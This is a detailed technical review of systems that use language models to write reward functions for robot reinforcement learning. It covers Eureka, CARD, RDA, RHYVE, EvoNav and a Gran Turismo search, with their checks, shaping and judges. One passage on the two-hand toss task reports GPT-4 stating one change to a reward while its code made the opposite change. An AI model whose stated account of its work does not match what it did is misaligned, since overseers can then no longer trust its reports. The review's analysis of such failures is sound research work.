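A weighted sum counts every term at every step, which causes problems when the parts of a task must be done in order. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the CARD system and includes the first reward that GPT-4 wrote for lifting a cube by 20 centimetres. This reward gave 0.5 per step for holding the cube and 1 per step once the cube was high enough, minus small penalties for distance and effort. At one evaluation during training, the robot collected 77 of a possible 100 points per episode for holding the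 cube but never lifted it to the target height.

A staged reward splits the task into steps and credits the robot for the steps it has finished and for progress on the current one. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write such rewards in three parts. The first is a list of subtasks. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, these are "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". The second is a function that takes the current state and returns the number of the current subtask, counting from zero. The third measures progress within that subtask, from 0 to 1. The overall progress $\Phi$ is the subtask number plus the progress within the subtask. A gripper halfway to the object has a $\Phi$ of 0.5, and an object 60% of the way to the goal has a $\Phi$ of 2.6.

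The subtask number depends only on the current state, so $\Phi$ falls again if the agent drops an object. Potteiger and colleagues get a similar effect by giving each subtask a logical condition that adds a reward when it becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again. The penalty could be a problem if finishing the task requires the agent to undo an earlier subtask, so their solver looks for ways to finish the whole task with every subtask still complete.

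Progress is simpler to describe than a whole reward, but the code can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues print GPT-4o's program for picking and placing, which has at least two errors. During the move to the goal, the program divides the remaining distance by how far the object has moved, when it should divide by the initial distance to the goal. If the object has moved 1 centimetre and has 20 to go, progress in that stage is 1 − 20 = −19, and $\Phi$ is −17. In the last stage, the program sets $\Phi$ to 1 instead of 4.

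These errors would be serious if the robot received $\Phi$ itself as its reward at every step. Lifting the object would bring a huge loss of reward, and finishing the task would give less reward than holding the object close to the goal. Zhang and colleagues instead reward the change in $\Phi$.

### Potential-based shaping

Their reward is

$$r = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + b$$

where $b$ is a bonus that the robot receives only on success. The first two terms are the addition that, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), leaves the best policy unchanged. It is known as potential-based shaping, with $\Phi$ as the potential. The reason shows up when the shaping terms are added over an episode of $T$ steps:

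$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every $\Phi$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves the value at the start, which the policy can't influence, and the value at the end, which the discount shrinks towards zero in a long episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 steps, the discount reduces the end value to less than 1% of its size. In short episodes, the designer should set $\Phi$ to zero in the final state. A policy can't accumulate reward by staying near the goal or by moving back and forth, because the gains and losses cancel.

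The theorem holds for any $\Phi$ with finite values, including the faulty one GPT-4o wrote. Errors in $\Phi$ can't change which policy is best, but they can make that policy harder to find. For example, a robot that lifts the object loses about 18 points at once and gets them back only if it continues the task. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimates, shaping with $\Phi$ is equivalent to adding $\Phi$ to its initial estimates. They present this as a reason for faster learning, but that only follows if $\Phi$ is a good estimate.

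The experiments support rewarding the change in $\Phi$ rather than $\Phi$ itself. When Zhang and colleagues used $\Phi$ directly as the reward, the reward per episode kept rising during training, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. Their full method got the best results on nearly all of 15 simulated arm tasks. On two of the harder ones, taking an object out of a hole and setting a peg upright, its success rate was close to 100%, while the methods they compared it with stayed below 15%. Those methods included an expert-written reward and rewards from Text2Reward, but not an iterative search such as Eureka's. Some of the gain also came from telling the policy the name of the current subtask.

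*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that a designer with no special knowledge of the environment can't rule out that a shaping term of any other form will change the best policy. Generated rewards are seldom potential-based. The cube, cabinet and lifting programs shown above each reward the agent for being in a state, and Eureka's prompt gives advice on exponentials and scales but doesn't mention potentials. A potential-based term also needs the previous state, which a reward function can use only if the environment stores it.

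Eureka's cube reward can favor holding the cube just short of the target. When the cube reaches a target pose, the benchmark immediately sets a new random one, and neither version of the program gives a bonus for success. In the revised version, a hand that holds the cube 10 degrees short of the target receives 0.94 from the rotation term at every step. Reaching the target brings a new one that is probably far away, where the term is close to zero, so the policy with the highest reward would never reach the target.

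Training doesn't seem to have found the policy of holding the cube just short of its target. For the unedited program, which used only the rotation term at temperature 20, the term averaged about 0.3 over training while consecutive successes rose above 9. A hand holding the cube 10 degrees short would have averaged 0.96. Perhaps holding a cube a few degrees off target is harder than continuing to turn it. If so, the reward worked because the hand had trouble holding the cube still, and a better learner or an easier object might have exposed the flaw.

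### Checks before training

Training a policy on one reward took between half an hour and four hours in Sun and colleagues' experiments, so it makes sense to reject bad programs before training. The simplest check is to run the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests whether each program parses, defines a function with the expected inputs and outputs, and avoids forbidden commands. The program then has to run for one step of the environment and return finite numbers of the right shape within 60 seconds. This catches invented variables, mismatched arrays and exponentials that overflow. The inverted spin penalty would pass these checks, because 0.61 and 0.00005 are both finite numbers.

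How often this check is needed depends on the method and the model. Sun and colleagues measured the share of generated programs that failed to run on 12 arm tasks, using a GPT-4 model from late 2023:

| Method | Programs that failed to run | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 6% | 2,311 |
| Text2Reward | 48% | 1,724 |
| Eureka | 17% | 662,883 |
| CARD | 12% | 14,182 |

Language to Rewards fails least because the model only sets parameters for terms that people have already written. Text2Reward's failures came mostly from undefined variables and ignored templates. (The token figures count one pass for the first two methods and a whole search for the others.)

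The systems also handle code errors differently. Text2Reward returns the error message to the model until the code runs. Eureka generates 16 programs at once, and in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. CARD discards the program and generates a new one, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues chose this because a model that is told to fix an error may also change the logic of the reward.

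CARD's main contribution is a way to check a new reward before training a policy on it. After training a policy on the first reward, CARD stores 100 recorded episodes, called trajectories, and notes which ones succeeded. It then scores these trajectories with each new reward. Sun and colleagues call a reward order-preserving if every success scores above every failure, though in practice they accept it if the ordering is more than 80% accurate. If a reward fails the check, CARD skips training and gives the language model the accuracy and a step-by-step account of one success and one failure, which the model uses to write another version.

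The comparison uses the average reward per step because an episode usually ends when the robot succeeds, so a long failure could otherwise outscore a short success by lasting longer. The published formula also discounts later rewards before dividing by the length, which would make the score depend partly on length again. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward of 1, a 100-step success would score 0.63 and a 500-step failure 0.20, so this uninformative reward would pass the comparison. The numbers in Sun and colleagues' example are plain averages, so their code probably omits the discount.

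In the cube-lifting example, GPT-4's second reward gave a successful trajectory of 104 steps an average of −1.64 and a failed one of 200 steps an average of −0.17. Because the failure scored higher, CARD skipped training. GPT-4 then halved the penalties for distance and effort and raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10. The success now averaged −0.82 and the failure −0.08, so the failure still scored higher and CARD rejected the reward again.

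The successful trajectory's total went from −170.08 to half that, to the last printed digit. This is possible only if the lifting and holding terms contributed nothing in either version, since GPT-4 did not halve their weights. A robot that had lifted the cube would have earned something from both, so either CARD labelled the trajectory wrongly or it did not recover the cube's height and the grasp correctly from the recording. Yet GPT-4's written analysis described the trajectory as earning the lifting reward in its last steps. The check depends on accurately recorded and labelled trajectories, and it needs at least one real success, which an early policy on a hard task may not provide.

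Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of the 12 tasks. Removing the feedback from this check worsened the results on the three tasks where they tried this. CARD needs little training mainly because it writes one reward at a time. With two revisions per search, the check can avoid at most two of three training runs, whereas Eureka trains up to 80 policies in one search. In the comparison by *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD used about a tenth of the simulation steps of the other methods and did worse, though by less than the difference in steps would suggest. Its trajectory check worked only on the Meta-World tasks, which report success directly, and let every reward through elsewhere.

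The same benchmark paper tried a different check that needs no earlier training. Meta-World includes scripted expert controllers for its tasks. Before training on a reward, the system checked whether that reward gave the expert a higher score than a policy that moves at random. The check rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates.

The check may have rejected nothing because it was too easy to pass. An arm that moves at random rarely gets near the object, so almost any reward that increases as the gripper approaches will rank the expert higher. CARD's comparison can be much closer, such as between a robot that grasps and lifts the cube and one that only grasps it. The model also matters, because Claude Opus 5 wrote these candidates and is far stronger than the GPT-4 models used in Eureka and CARD. So the result doesn't show that CARD's check would reject nothing.

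Removing the expert check had no measurable effect in one comparison. In another, the average success rate on four tasks fell by 0.12, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. If the drop was real, it may be because the check in that comparison also showed the model how much reward the expert received under each reward function, and the model lost this information when the check was removed.

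## Training a policy on each candidate and reporting back to the model

Once a candidate reward passes the code checks, Eureka trains a new policy on it, measures the policy's fitness and sends GPT-4 a written report. Reading the code can't replace the training run, as the inverted spin penalty showed.

### What one training run involves

Eureka trains its policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The current policy acts in the simulator for a short time while the system records each state, action and reward. A neural network called the critic predicts the return from each state. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives each action an advantage $A$, which is positive if the action turned out better than the critic predicted. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to increase

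$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more likely raises the objective only until the action is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy. This keeps one lucky batch of experience from changing the policy drastically. PPO then discards the batch, because the policy that produced it has changed, and collects a new one.

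Discarding experience makes PPO stable, but it also means PPO needs a lot of data, which massively parallel simulation supplies. Isaac Gym, the simulator that Eureka uses, runs thousands of copies of a robot at once on a single graphics processor. Ma and colleagues put the speedup in learning at up to 1,000 times, enough to cut about six weeks of training to an hour.

The total compute is still large. One Eureka search runs five rounds of 16 candidates, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task. That is 400 trained policies per task, or 11,600 for all 29 tasks, not counting the extra runs that score the final rewards. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors, so a policy used at most 2.4 processor-hours on average. Harder simulations still take many hours on newer hardware. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 93 searches on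 two humanoid tasks, with 40 policies each, used about 2,200 hours on H200 processors, or roughly 24 hours per search.

A single training run is a noisy measurement of a candidate reward. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to open a cabinet drawer in eight runs that used the same reward and differed only in random seed. The success scores peaked at 0.69, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in four of the runs and never passed 0.03 in the other four. A search that trains once per candidate may therefore discard a good reward after an unlucky run.

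The learner's settings also affect the result. Ma and colleagues kept each benchmark's PPO settings, which its designers had tuned for the human-written reward. This puts the generated rewards at a disadvantage in the comparison with human ones. It also means the search favors rewards that suit those settings, and these rewards may do worse under others.

### Reward reflection

A single fitness score shows whether a policy succeeded but gives the model little idea what to change. Eureka therefore sends back a report that Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. During training, the system records the average value of each reward component at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, along with the fitness and the length of the episodes. It prints each series as a line of text with its maximum, mean and minimum, and adds these instructions:

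- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a component hardly changes during training, change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

Eureka prompts GPT-4 to analyse each component in this way before writing any code. To save space, Eureka keeps only the latest reward and its report in the prompt, so GPT-4 has no record of which edits failed two rounds earlier.

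Ma and colleagues print the full report on the humanoid program with the oversized speed term. GPT-4 wrote that program after dropping a component that had stayed at 0 throughout training. The program's two terms were $e^{v}$ for a forward speed of $v$ metres per second and $e^{h}$ for a torso height of $h$ metres. The table shows four of the report's ten checkpoints.

| Recorded value | 1st checkpoint | 4th | 7th | 10th |
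|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Fitness | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length in steps | 32 | 124 | 135 | 136 |

The speed component had grown to about 60 times the size of the posture component, which had not changed. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term had little effect, changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$, and added a penalty on the size of the motor commands. The fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

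Dividing the height by 10 made the flat component even flatter, so the edit makes sense only because the speed term shrank more. Under the old reward, speeding up from 4 to 5 metres per second added about 270 times as much reward as raising the torso from 1.2 to 1.3 metres. Under the new one, it added about 43 times as much. Posture still counted for little, but its effect relative to speed was about six times larger.

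A component can be flat because the learner can't improve it, because the robot already satisfies it, or because it has nothing to do with the task, and the report doesn't distinguish between these cases. In another example from Ma and colleagues, two robot hands had to toss an object from one palm to the other. The search started from the human-written reward, which fell as the object's distance from the target position and its rotation error grew. During training the average rotation error stayed between 2.19 and 2.22 radians. Two randomly chosen orientations differ by 2.21 radians on average, so the policy had learned nothing about rotation.

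GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part alone, but its code made the reward less sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance. The old reward was $e^{-10d - 0.2\theta}$, with $d$ for distance and $\theta$ for rotation error, and the new one was $e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$. The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. The likely explanation is that the benchmark counts a catch by position only, so the accidental change brought the reward closer to what the benchmark measures. The model's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to why an edit worked.

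To measure how much the component data helped, Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka with reports that contained only the fitness at each checkpoint. The scores are on a scale where a policy trained directly on the fitness function gets 0 and one trained on the expert's reward gets 1. Removing the component values lowered the score by 28.6% on average over the nine Isaac tasks, and by more on robots with many joints and sensors.

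That average may lean on a few tasks, because scores on this scale can be extreme. One of Eureka's cabinet rewards scored 11.98, and Ma and colleagues capped each task at 3 when they computed their headline average. The result also may not carry over to newer systems. In the ablations of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, per-component feedback brought no clear benefit, although summarising the feedback did. Those tests used different tasks and a much stronger model, which may need less help to work out what went wrong. (Other systems replace or supplement the numbers with comments on videos of the policy.)

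### Rewards that help at one stage and not another

Reward reflection covers a whole training run, but a reward's usefulness can change during the run. Eureka's revised rotation term, which is steep only near the target, gives little guidance to an untrained hand but helps one that already gets close. By contrast, a reward for moving the gripper toward a drawer handle gets the arm started but later encourages it to stay at the handle.

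Wu and colleagues built RHYVE to find out when a comparison between rewards can be trusted. They pause training at a checkpoint and copy the learner's full state, including the policy, the critic and the optimiser state. They train each copy, called a fork, briefly under a different reward and score all the forks with the same success measure. Because the forks start from the same policy, differences in early luck don't affect the comparison. They repeat the forks and trust a result only if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time and its lead is reliably above 0.01.

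They applied this to the drawer task with three candidate rewards, labelled A, B and C here. The table shows which reward won most often, how often it won, and whether the result met their standard.

| Checkpoint | Forks of 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75%, no | A, 50%, no | A, 50%, no | A, 50%, no |
| 1,000 | B, 100%, no | C, 50%, no | C, 100%, yes | C, 100%, yes |
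| 1,500 | B, 75%, yes | B, 100%, yes | C, 50%, no | C, 100%, yes |
| 2,000 | B, 50%, no | B, 50%, no | C, 50%, no | C, 100%, no |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings are unreliable while the policy is weak and become informative once it is competent enough. The first claim is well supported. At checkpoint 500, A ranked first in forks of every length, but the margins were tiny and did not meet the standard, and A never ranked first at a later checkpoint. The evidence that rankings settle later is weaker. At checkpoint 1,500, B reliably ranked first in the short forks and C in the longest ones, and at 2,000 no result met the standard.

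RHYVE uses these comparisons to choose between a single reward for the whole run and a schedule that starts with one reward and switches to another. On the drawer task, Wu and colleagues compared training on the task-faithful reward throughout with a short warm-up on a dense reward followed by a switch to the task-faithful one. They used eight seeds for each:

| Training method | Highest success score | Score at the end |
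|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the forks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up of 50, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up of 100, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The gap in highest scores is weak evidence for the schedule. A paired test gave p = 0.305, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 30% of the time if the schedule had no effect. Extra training closed most of the gap, and doubling the warm-up nearly closed it too. The final scores favour the schedule more clearly, because nearly every policy trained without a warm-up had lost its skill by the end. A system that scores each run by its best checkpoint, as Eureka does, would not detect this collapse.

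The four seeds that had failed almost completely without the warm-up peaked between 0.18 and 0.66 with it, while the three that had done best without it got worse. This fits the idea that a dense reward helps a stuck learner start to improve, although some reversal would also appear by chance in runs this noisy.

When Wu and colleagues trained on only the early reward or only a later one, scores peaked at 0.013 over five seeds each. They conclude that the combination matters. The late-only score is hard to reconcile with the 0.215 in the table, which also came from a single task-faithful reward.

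Wu and colleagues report that they selected the schedule from the fork comparisons on three seeds and then tested it on the other five. But the best warm-up lasted 50, while the fork comparisons were not reliable before checkpoint 1,000. If both numbers count the same unit, it is unclear how the researchers could have used the comparisons to choose when to switch.

Wu and colleagues also tried rewards written by a language model. The warm-up raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of three, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another, where not switching did best on the three selection seeds. Every method reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task, so neither task gave any evidence about schedules. They therefore present RHYVE as a diagnostic for small sets of rewards. With three candidates, the forks took about 29 minutes and always identified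 the best reward, but with ten they took about 98 minutes and identified it half the time.

Switching rewards also disrupts learning, because the critic still predicts returns under the old reward and its advantage estimates are wrong until it learns the new one. Wu and colleagues tried resetting the critic and, separately, using the old critic as a potential for shaping, but neither was consistently better than simply switching.

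### Spending less on each candidate

The most direct way to reduce simulation is to stop runs early. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares two searches of 24 training runs each on four robot-arm tasks. The searches matched except that one stopped a run when the policy's return under its own candidate reward stopped improving. That search used 10.7 million simulation steps instead of 24.8 million and did no worse. With three seeds per task, this is only weak evidence that the later steps were often unnecessary. Early stopping, like any short trial, favours rewards that the policy learns from quickly. It would discard a reward under which the arm takes a long time to learn to grasp before its success rate rises, and the unreliable early rankings in RHYVE suggest that this could happen often.

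Another way is to avoid relearning the basics. The system ROSKA, from *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), trains six candidates per round instead of Eureka's 16. After the first round, new policies no longer start from random weights. Their starting weights are a blend, which can be written as

$$\theta_0 = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

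where $\theta_{\text{best}}$ is the best policy so far and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the new policy has all the old skills, but also old habits that the new reward may not want and that it may be slow to unlearn. With $\alpha = 0$ it starts from nothing. ROSKA chooses $\alpha$ with Bayesian optimisation, which runs short training probes at a few values and uses the results to decide which value to try next. The best policy then gets an extended run of 2,500 epochs.

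Starting each run from the best policy so far saves the training steps in which every policy would otherwise learn the same first movements. It also compares rewards on a policy that already has some skill, and RHYVE's results suggest that such comparisons are more meaningful. The drawback is that a candidate's score also depends on the inherited policy. If that policy opens the drawer 60% of the time and a new reward merely preserves that skill, the reward will look good, though it might teach an untrained arm nothing. This matters little to someone who only wants the final policy, but anyone who wants to reuse the reward on another robot should retrain from random weights first. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear gain in performance from starting with the best policy so far.

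LaRes, another system that the same benchmark paper describes, reuses experience instead of weights. It maintains a population of rewards written by a language model and trains a separate agent on each. The agents don't use PPO but an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from experience that a different policy collected. All of them draw on a common replay buffer, which is a store of past transitions. A transition records a state, an action and the next state, and the physics that produced it doesn't depend on the reward. LaRes can therefore compute what each reward function would have paid for it:

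$$(s, a, s') \;\rightarrow\; r_1(s,a,s'),\; r_2(s,a,s'),\; \dots,\; r_K(s,a,s')$$

One step of simulation thus gives a training example to each of $K$ agents. LaRes uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent collects the next data, picking each agent with about the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one as an example, and their agents restart from the best agent.

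The method reduces the number of simulation steps, but each agent still has to update its own networks. It is therefore more useful for slow simulators than for Isaac Gym, where steps are fast. The buffer must also store every variable that a later reward might use, such as contact forces.

The comparison between rewards can be unfair because the favoured agents produced most of the behaviour in the buffer. If a reward would lead an arm to hook the drawer with one finger and no agent has tried that, relabelling the old data doesn't show how well it would work. The agent for that reward has to estimate the value of actions it has never seen, and its early results may be so poor that Thompson sampling seldom selects it to collect its own data.

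EvoNav, by Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, replaces most of the training with cheaper tests. Its task is to steer a robot through a crowd of up to 20 people in a 12-metre-square space. The search keeps eight candidates and runs in stages:

| Stage | Test for each candidate | Rounds | Training steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Does the reward rank recorded trips correctly? | 10 | 0 |
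| Small policies | Train a simple policy for 8,000 steps | 16 | about 1 million |
| Full policies | Train the full policy for 10 million steps | 3 | 240 million |

The recorded data consist of 100 scenes with ten robot trips through each. At each moment of a scene, a fixed rule ranks the ten trips, with reaching the goal first, making progress second and colliding last. A second ranking orders them by the reward each has collected so far under the candidate. The candidate's score is the average rank correlation between the two rankings, and each round takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In the later stages, the language model receives measures such as the success rate, travel time and distance kept from people, and edits each reward in response.

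With randomised human behaviour, the final policy reached its goal in 93.2% of trips, compared with 91.4% for CARD's reward, 89.4% for the hand-written reward and 86.7% for Eureka's, all with the same policy network. Policies trained on rewards from the recorded-data stage alone reached 90.1%, and adding the small policies raised this to 92.9%. The last stage used over 99% of the training steps and added 0.3 points, which is within the noise, though it also cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% while timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

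Zhao and colleagues report that an EvoNav search took 9.2 processor-hours, against 36 for CARD. EvoNav's published algorithm carries all eight candidates into the last stage, which makes 24 full training runs, averaging less than half an hour each. CARD's designers trained at most three policies per search, so 36 hours would mean at least 12 hours per policy. Zhao and colleagues probably ran CARD for many more rounds, in which case the difference in processor time depends on how many rounds they chose.

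The quick tests can mislead. A reward given only on arrival would rank the finished trips correctly but give an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from. The recorded trips also can't reveal a loophole that none of them uses. The small policies train for only 8,000 steps, about 80 episodes of the length that EvoNav uses to evaluate them. The drawer experiments gave unreliable rankings for policies that weak.

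The approach works only if candidates that do well on the low-compute tests also do well after full training. Zhao and colleagues proposed to check this with rank correlations between the stages, but instead they report that the scores have similar distributions in each stage, with most candidates near the top. This doesn't establish that the ranking carries over, since the best candidate in one stage could be the worst in the next without changing the distributions.

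## Who judges the trained policy

After training a policy, whether for 8,000 steps or 10 million, the search has to evaluate it. The evaluation determines which reward is kept, so in practice it defines the task. If it leaves something out, the search can favour policies that do badly in that respect. For this evaluation, current systems rely on a success measure written in code, a vision-language model that looks at images of the behaviour, a language model that reads descriptions of it, or people.

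### A success measure in code

Eureka uses the measures that came with its benchmarks, and most of them are a single line. For example, a pen counts as open when its cap is far enough from its body. A coded measure takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same behaviour the same score, but its author's choices define the task. In one Eureka task, two robot hands push two blocks to their goals. The measure gives 1 point if both blocks arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does and 0 if only the right one does. A search using this measure will favour a reward that teaches the left hand first, which the task description does not require.

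Ma and colleagues write that an ideal reward-design algorithm would work "without human supervision". Eureka meets this standard in a limited sense, since nobody has to step in once the search has started. But every round of the search depends on fitness functions that people wrote beforehand. Their paper lists as a limitation that the fitness function must exist and be easy for people to define.

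For many manipulation tasks, checking for success is much easier than writing a reward that guides a learner towards it. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) are therefore wrong about these tasks when they argue, in *REvolve*, that anyone who could write a good fitness measure could write a good reward just as easily. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), policies trained on 12 tabletop tasks with only the benchmark's success check as the reward succeeded 17% of the time, while policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards succeeded 74% of the time.

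The objection is stronger for tasks like driving, where the manner matters as much as the outcome. To compare human and coded judges, Hazra and colleagues also wrote a fitness function for a simulated car. It gives −1 for a collision. Otherwise it averages two scores, one for speed, which is full between 8 and 11.5 metres per second, and one for staying within half a metre of the planned path. That is already most of a reward function, and the expert-written reward in the same experiments has similar terms for speed and position. The task description also included smooth driving, which the fitness function doesn't measure. Similarly, the prompt for their humanoid task specifies human-like movement, but the fitness is the average forward speed, or zero if the robot falls.

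LEARN-Opt has the language model write the measure, which removes the hand-written code but leaves nobody to confirm that the measure fits the task.

### A vision-language model that scores subtasks

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to judge how a policy does a task as well as whether it succeeds. It uses GPT-5, which can read images, for every step except the training itself:

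1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and splits the instruction into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms that follow the subtasks.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate, and the system records several test episodes, called rollouts, as images and reward values.
4. For each rollout, GPT-5 describes what the robot did in each subtask, gives a score from 0 to 1 and explains the score.
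5. The system averages the scores and summarises the recurring failures for each subtask. The candidate with the highest average wins the round.
6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask that contributed to the failures. It then revises the winning reward, and the next round begins.

With $K$ rollouts and $J$ subtasks, candidate $n$ scores

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}$$

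where $s_{n,k,j}$ is the score for subtask $j$ in rollout $k$. The prompt allows only three values, 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success and 1 for success. It also tells the model to fail every subtask after a failed one unless there is clear evidence of later success. Lee and colleagues ran five rounds, with four candidates per round on the tabletop tasks and eight on four harder tasks for a simulated humanoid.

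In one of the humanoid tasks, the robot had to walk to a box, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. GPT-5 split this into seven subtasks. The third was to place both hands on the back of the box. Under an early policy, the robot moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. The benchmark's own check would have accepted this because the box was moving to the target. GPT-5 scored the third subtask 0.5 and wrote that the hand contact was weak. It then changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands.

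The revised reward multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the contact value of whichever hand had less contact. If the left hand's contact is 0.8 and the right hand is in the air, the average is 0.4 but the smaller value is 0, so the robot gets no reward for pushing the box. The robot reached full success early in the search, when its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. That score rose to 0.68 by the last round.

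A different vision-language model, GPT-4.1, produced those last two figures by rating videos, so their accuracy depends on how well such models judge videos. Lee and colleagues report that, across the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's but succeeded slightly less often.

Averaging the subtask scores can give a robot that completes the task the same score as one that fails. Suppose one robot delivers the package but gets 0.5 on two of the seven subtasks, hand contact and pushing, and 1 on the rest. Another does the first six perfectly but never delivers the package. Both score 6/7, or about 0.86, so the search does not rank the first robot above the second.

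The judge also relies on the reward used to train the policy. Its prompt includes the reward's code and the value of each reward component over time, with instructions to cite those values as evidence. Accurate components help, since a still image may not show whether a gripper is holding a charger. But a wrong component, like Eureka's inverted spin penalty, would mislead the judge by suggesting that a fast-spinning cube was behaving well.

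RDA also relies on people to define success. The environment code that GPT-5 reads contains the benchmark's success condition, and the last subtask has to describe meeting it. For example, a charger must be within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians of the target pose to count as plugged in. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. RDA adds a judgement of everything the success conditions leave out.

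Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on the charger and package tasks. With video analysis but no subtasks, the policies succeeded 83% of the time, and adding subtasks raised this to 100%. The score for following instructions rose only from 0.82 to 0.84. Subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

### Comparing races two at a time

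A judge may find it easier to choose between two policies than to score either one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for reward functions based on such choices. (This is Michel Ma, not the Yecheng Jason Ma who led the Eureka paper.) The team worked with Gran Turismo 7, a racing game for which Sony had already trained GT Sophy, an agent that races better than people. RL experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over time, whereas the new system's only goal was one deliberately vague sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

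Language models judge the trained drivers in place of a fitness function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, a filter keeps five, and the system trains a driver on each, which gives ten pairs to compare. For each pair, the system cuts the first lap or first three minutes of each driver's race, whichever is shorter, into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 receives matching clips of the two drivers, along with data such as their positions, and describes and compares what they did. A language model then reads all the descriptions for the pair and names the better driver, with no ties allowed. The team found that showing the clips side by side mattered, because the model only has to get the difference between the drivers right.

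The system turns the ten choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most likely. If driver A beats driver B in two of three comparisons, and B beats driver C in two of three, the best fit is a strength of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The model then predicts that A would beat C 4 times out of 5, although A and C were never compared.

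The Gran Turismo search makes little use of this ability because every pair meets exactly once. The model therefore ranks drivers in the same order as counting their wins would, and it can't separate drivers with equal wins.

After each round, one of the researchers watched the winning driver and wrote a comment for the next prompt. To see how much this mattered, the team ran two other versions of the search. One wrote and trained a single reward per round, as Text2Reward does, and kept the human comments. The other kept the ten rewards but replaced the human comments with a language model's summaries of the driving.

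The team ran each version ten times and tested the final drivers in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents, starting from last place. To check for fair driving, they measured how long each driver spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They set the limit for each measure at the worst value among five GT Sophy agents, and counted a driver that broke either limit as finishing last.

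| Result over ten searches | Ten rewards per round, human comments | One reward per round, human comments | Ten rewards per round, model's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers within the limits | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Drivers with a better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best driver finished on average 243 metres behind the leader, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert with 25 years of experience in the series. The difference between three and one in the bottom row could easily be luck, but the difference between ten and three in the top row is too large for that. So the automated judge could choose among drivers, but without a person's comments most searches ended with a driver that broke the rules.

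One likely reason is that a comparison always produces a winner. If all five drivers in a round bump other cars, the judge still picks one, and the search builds on that driver's reward. The person can say in a comment that the winner also drives badly. The model's summary could not do this well, because the prompt ruled out opinions on whether behaviour was good or bad.

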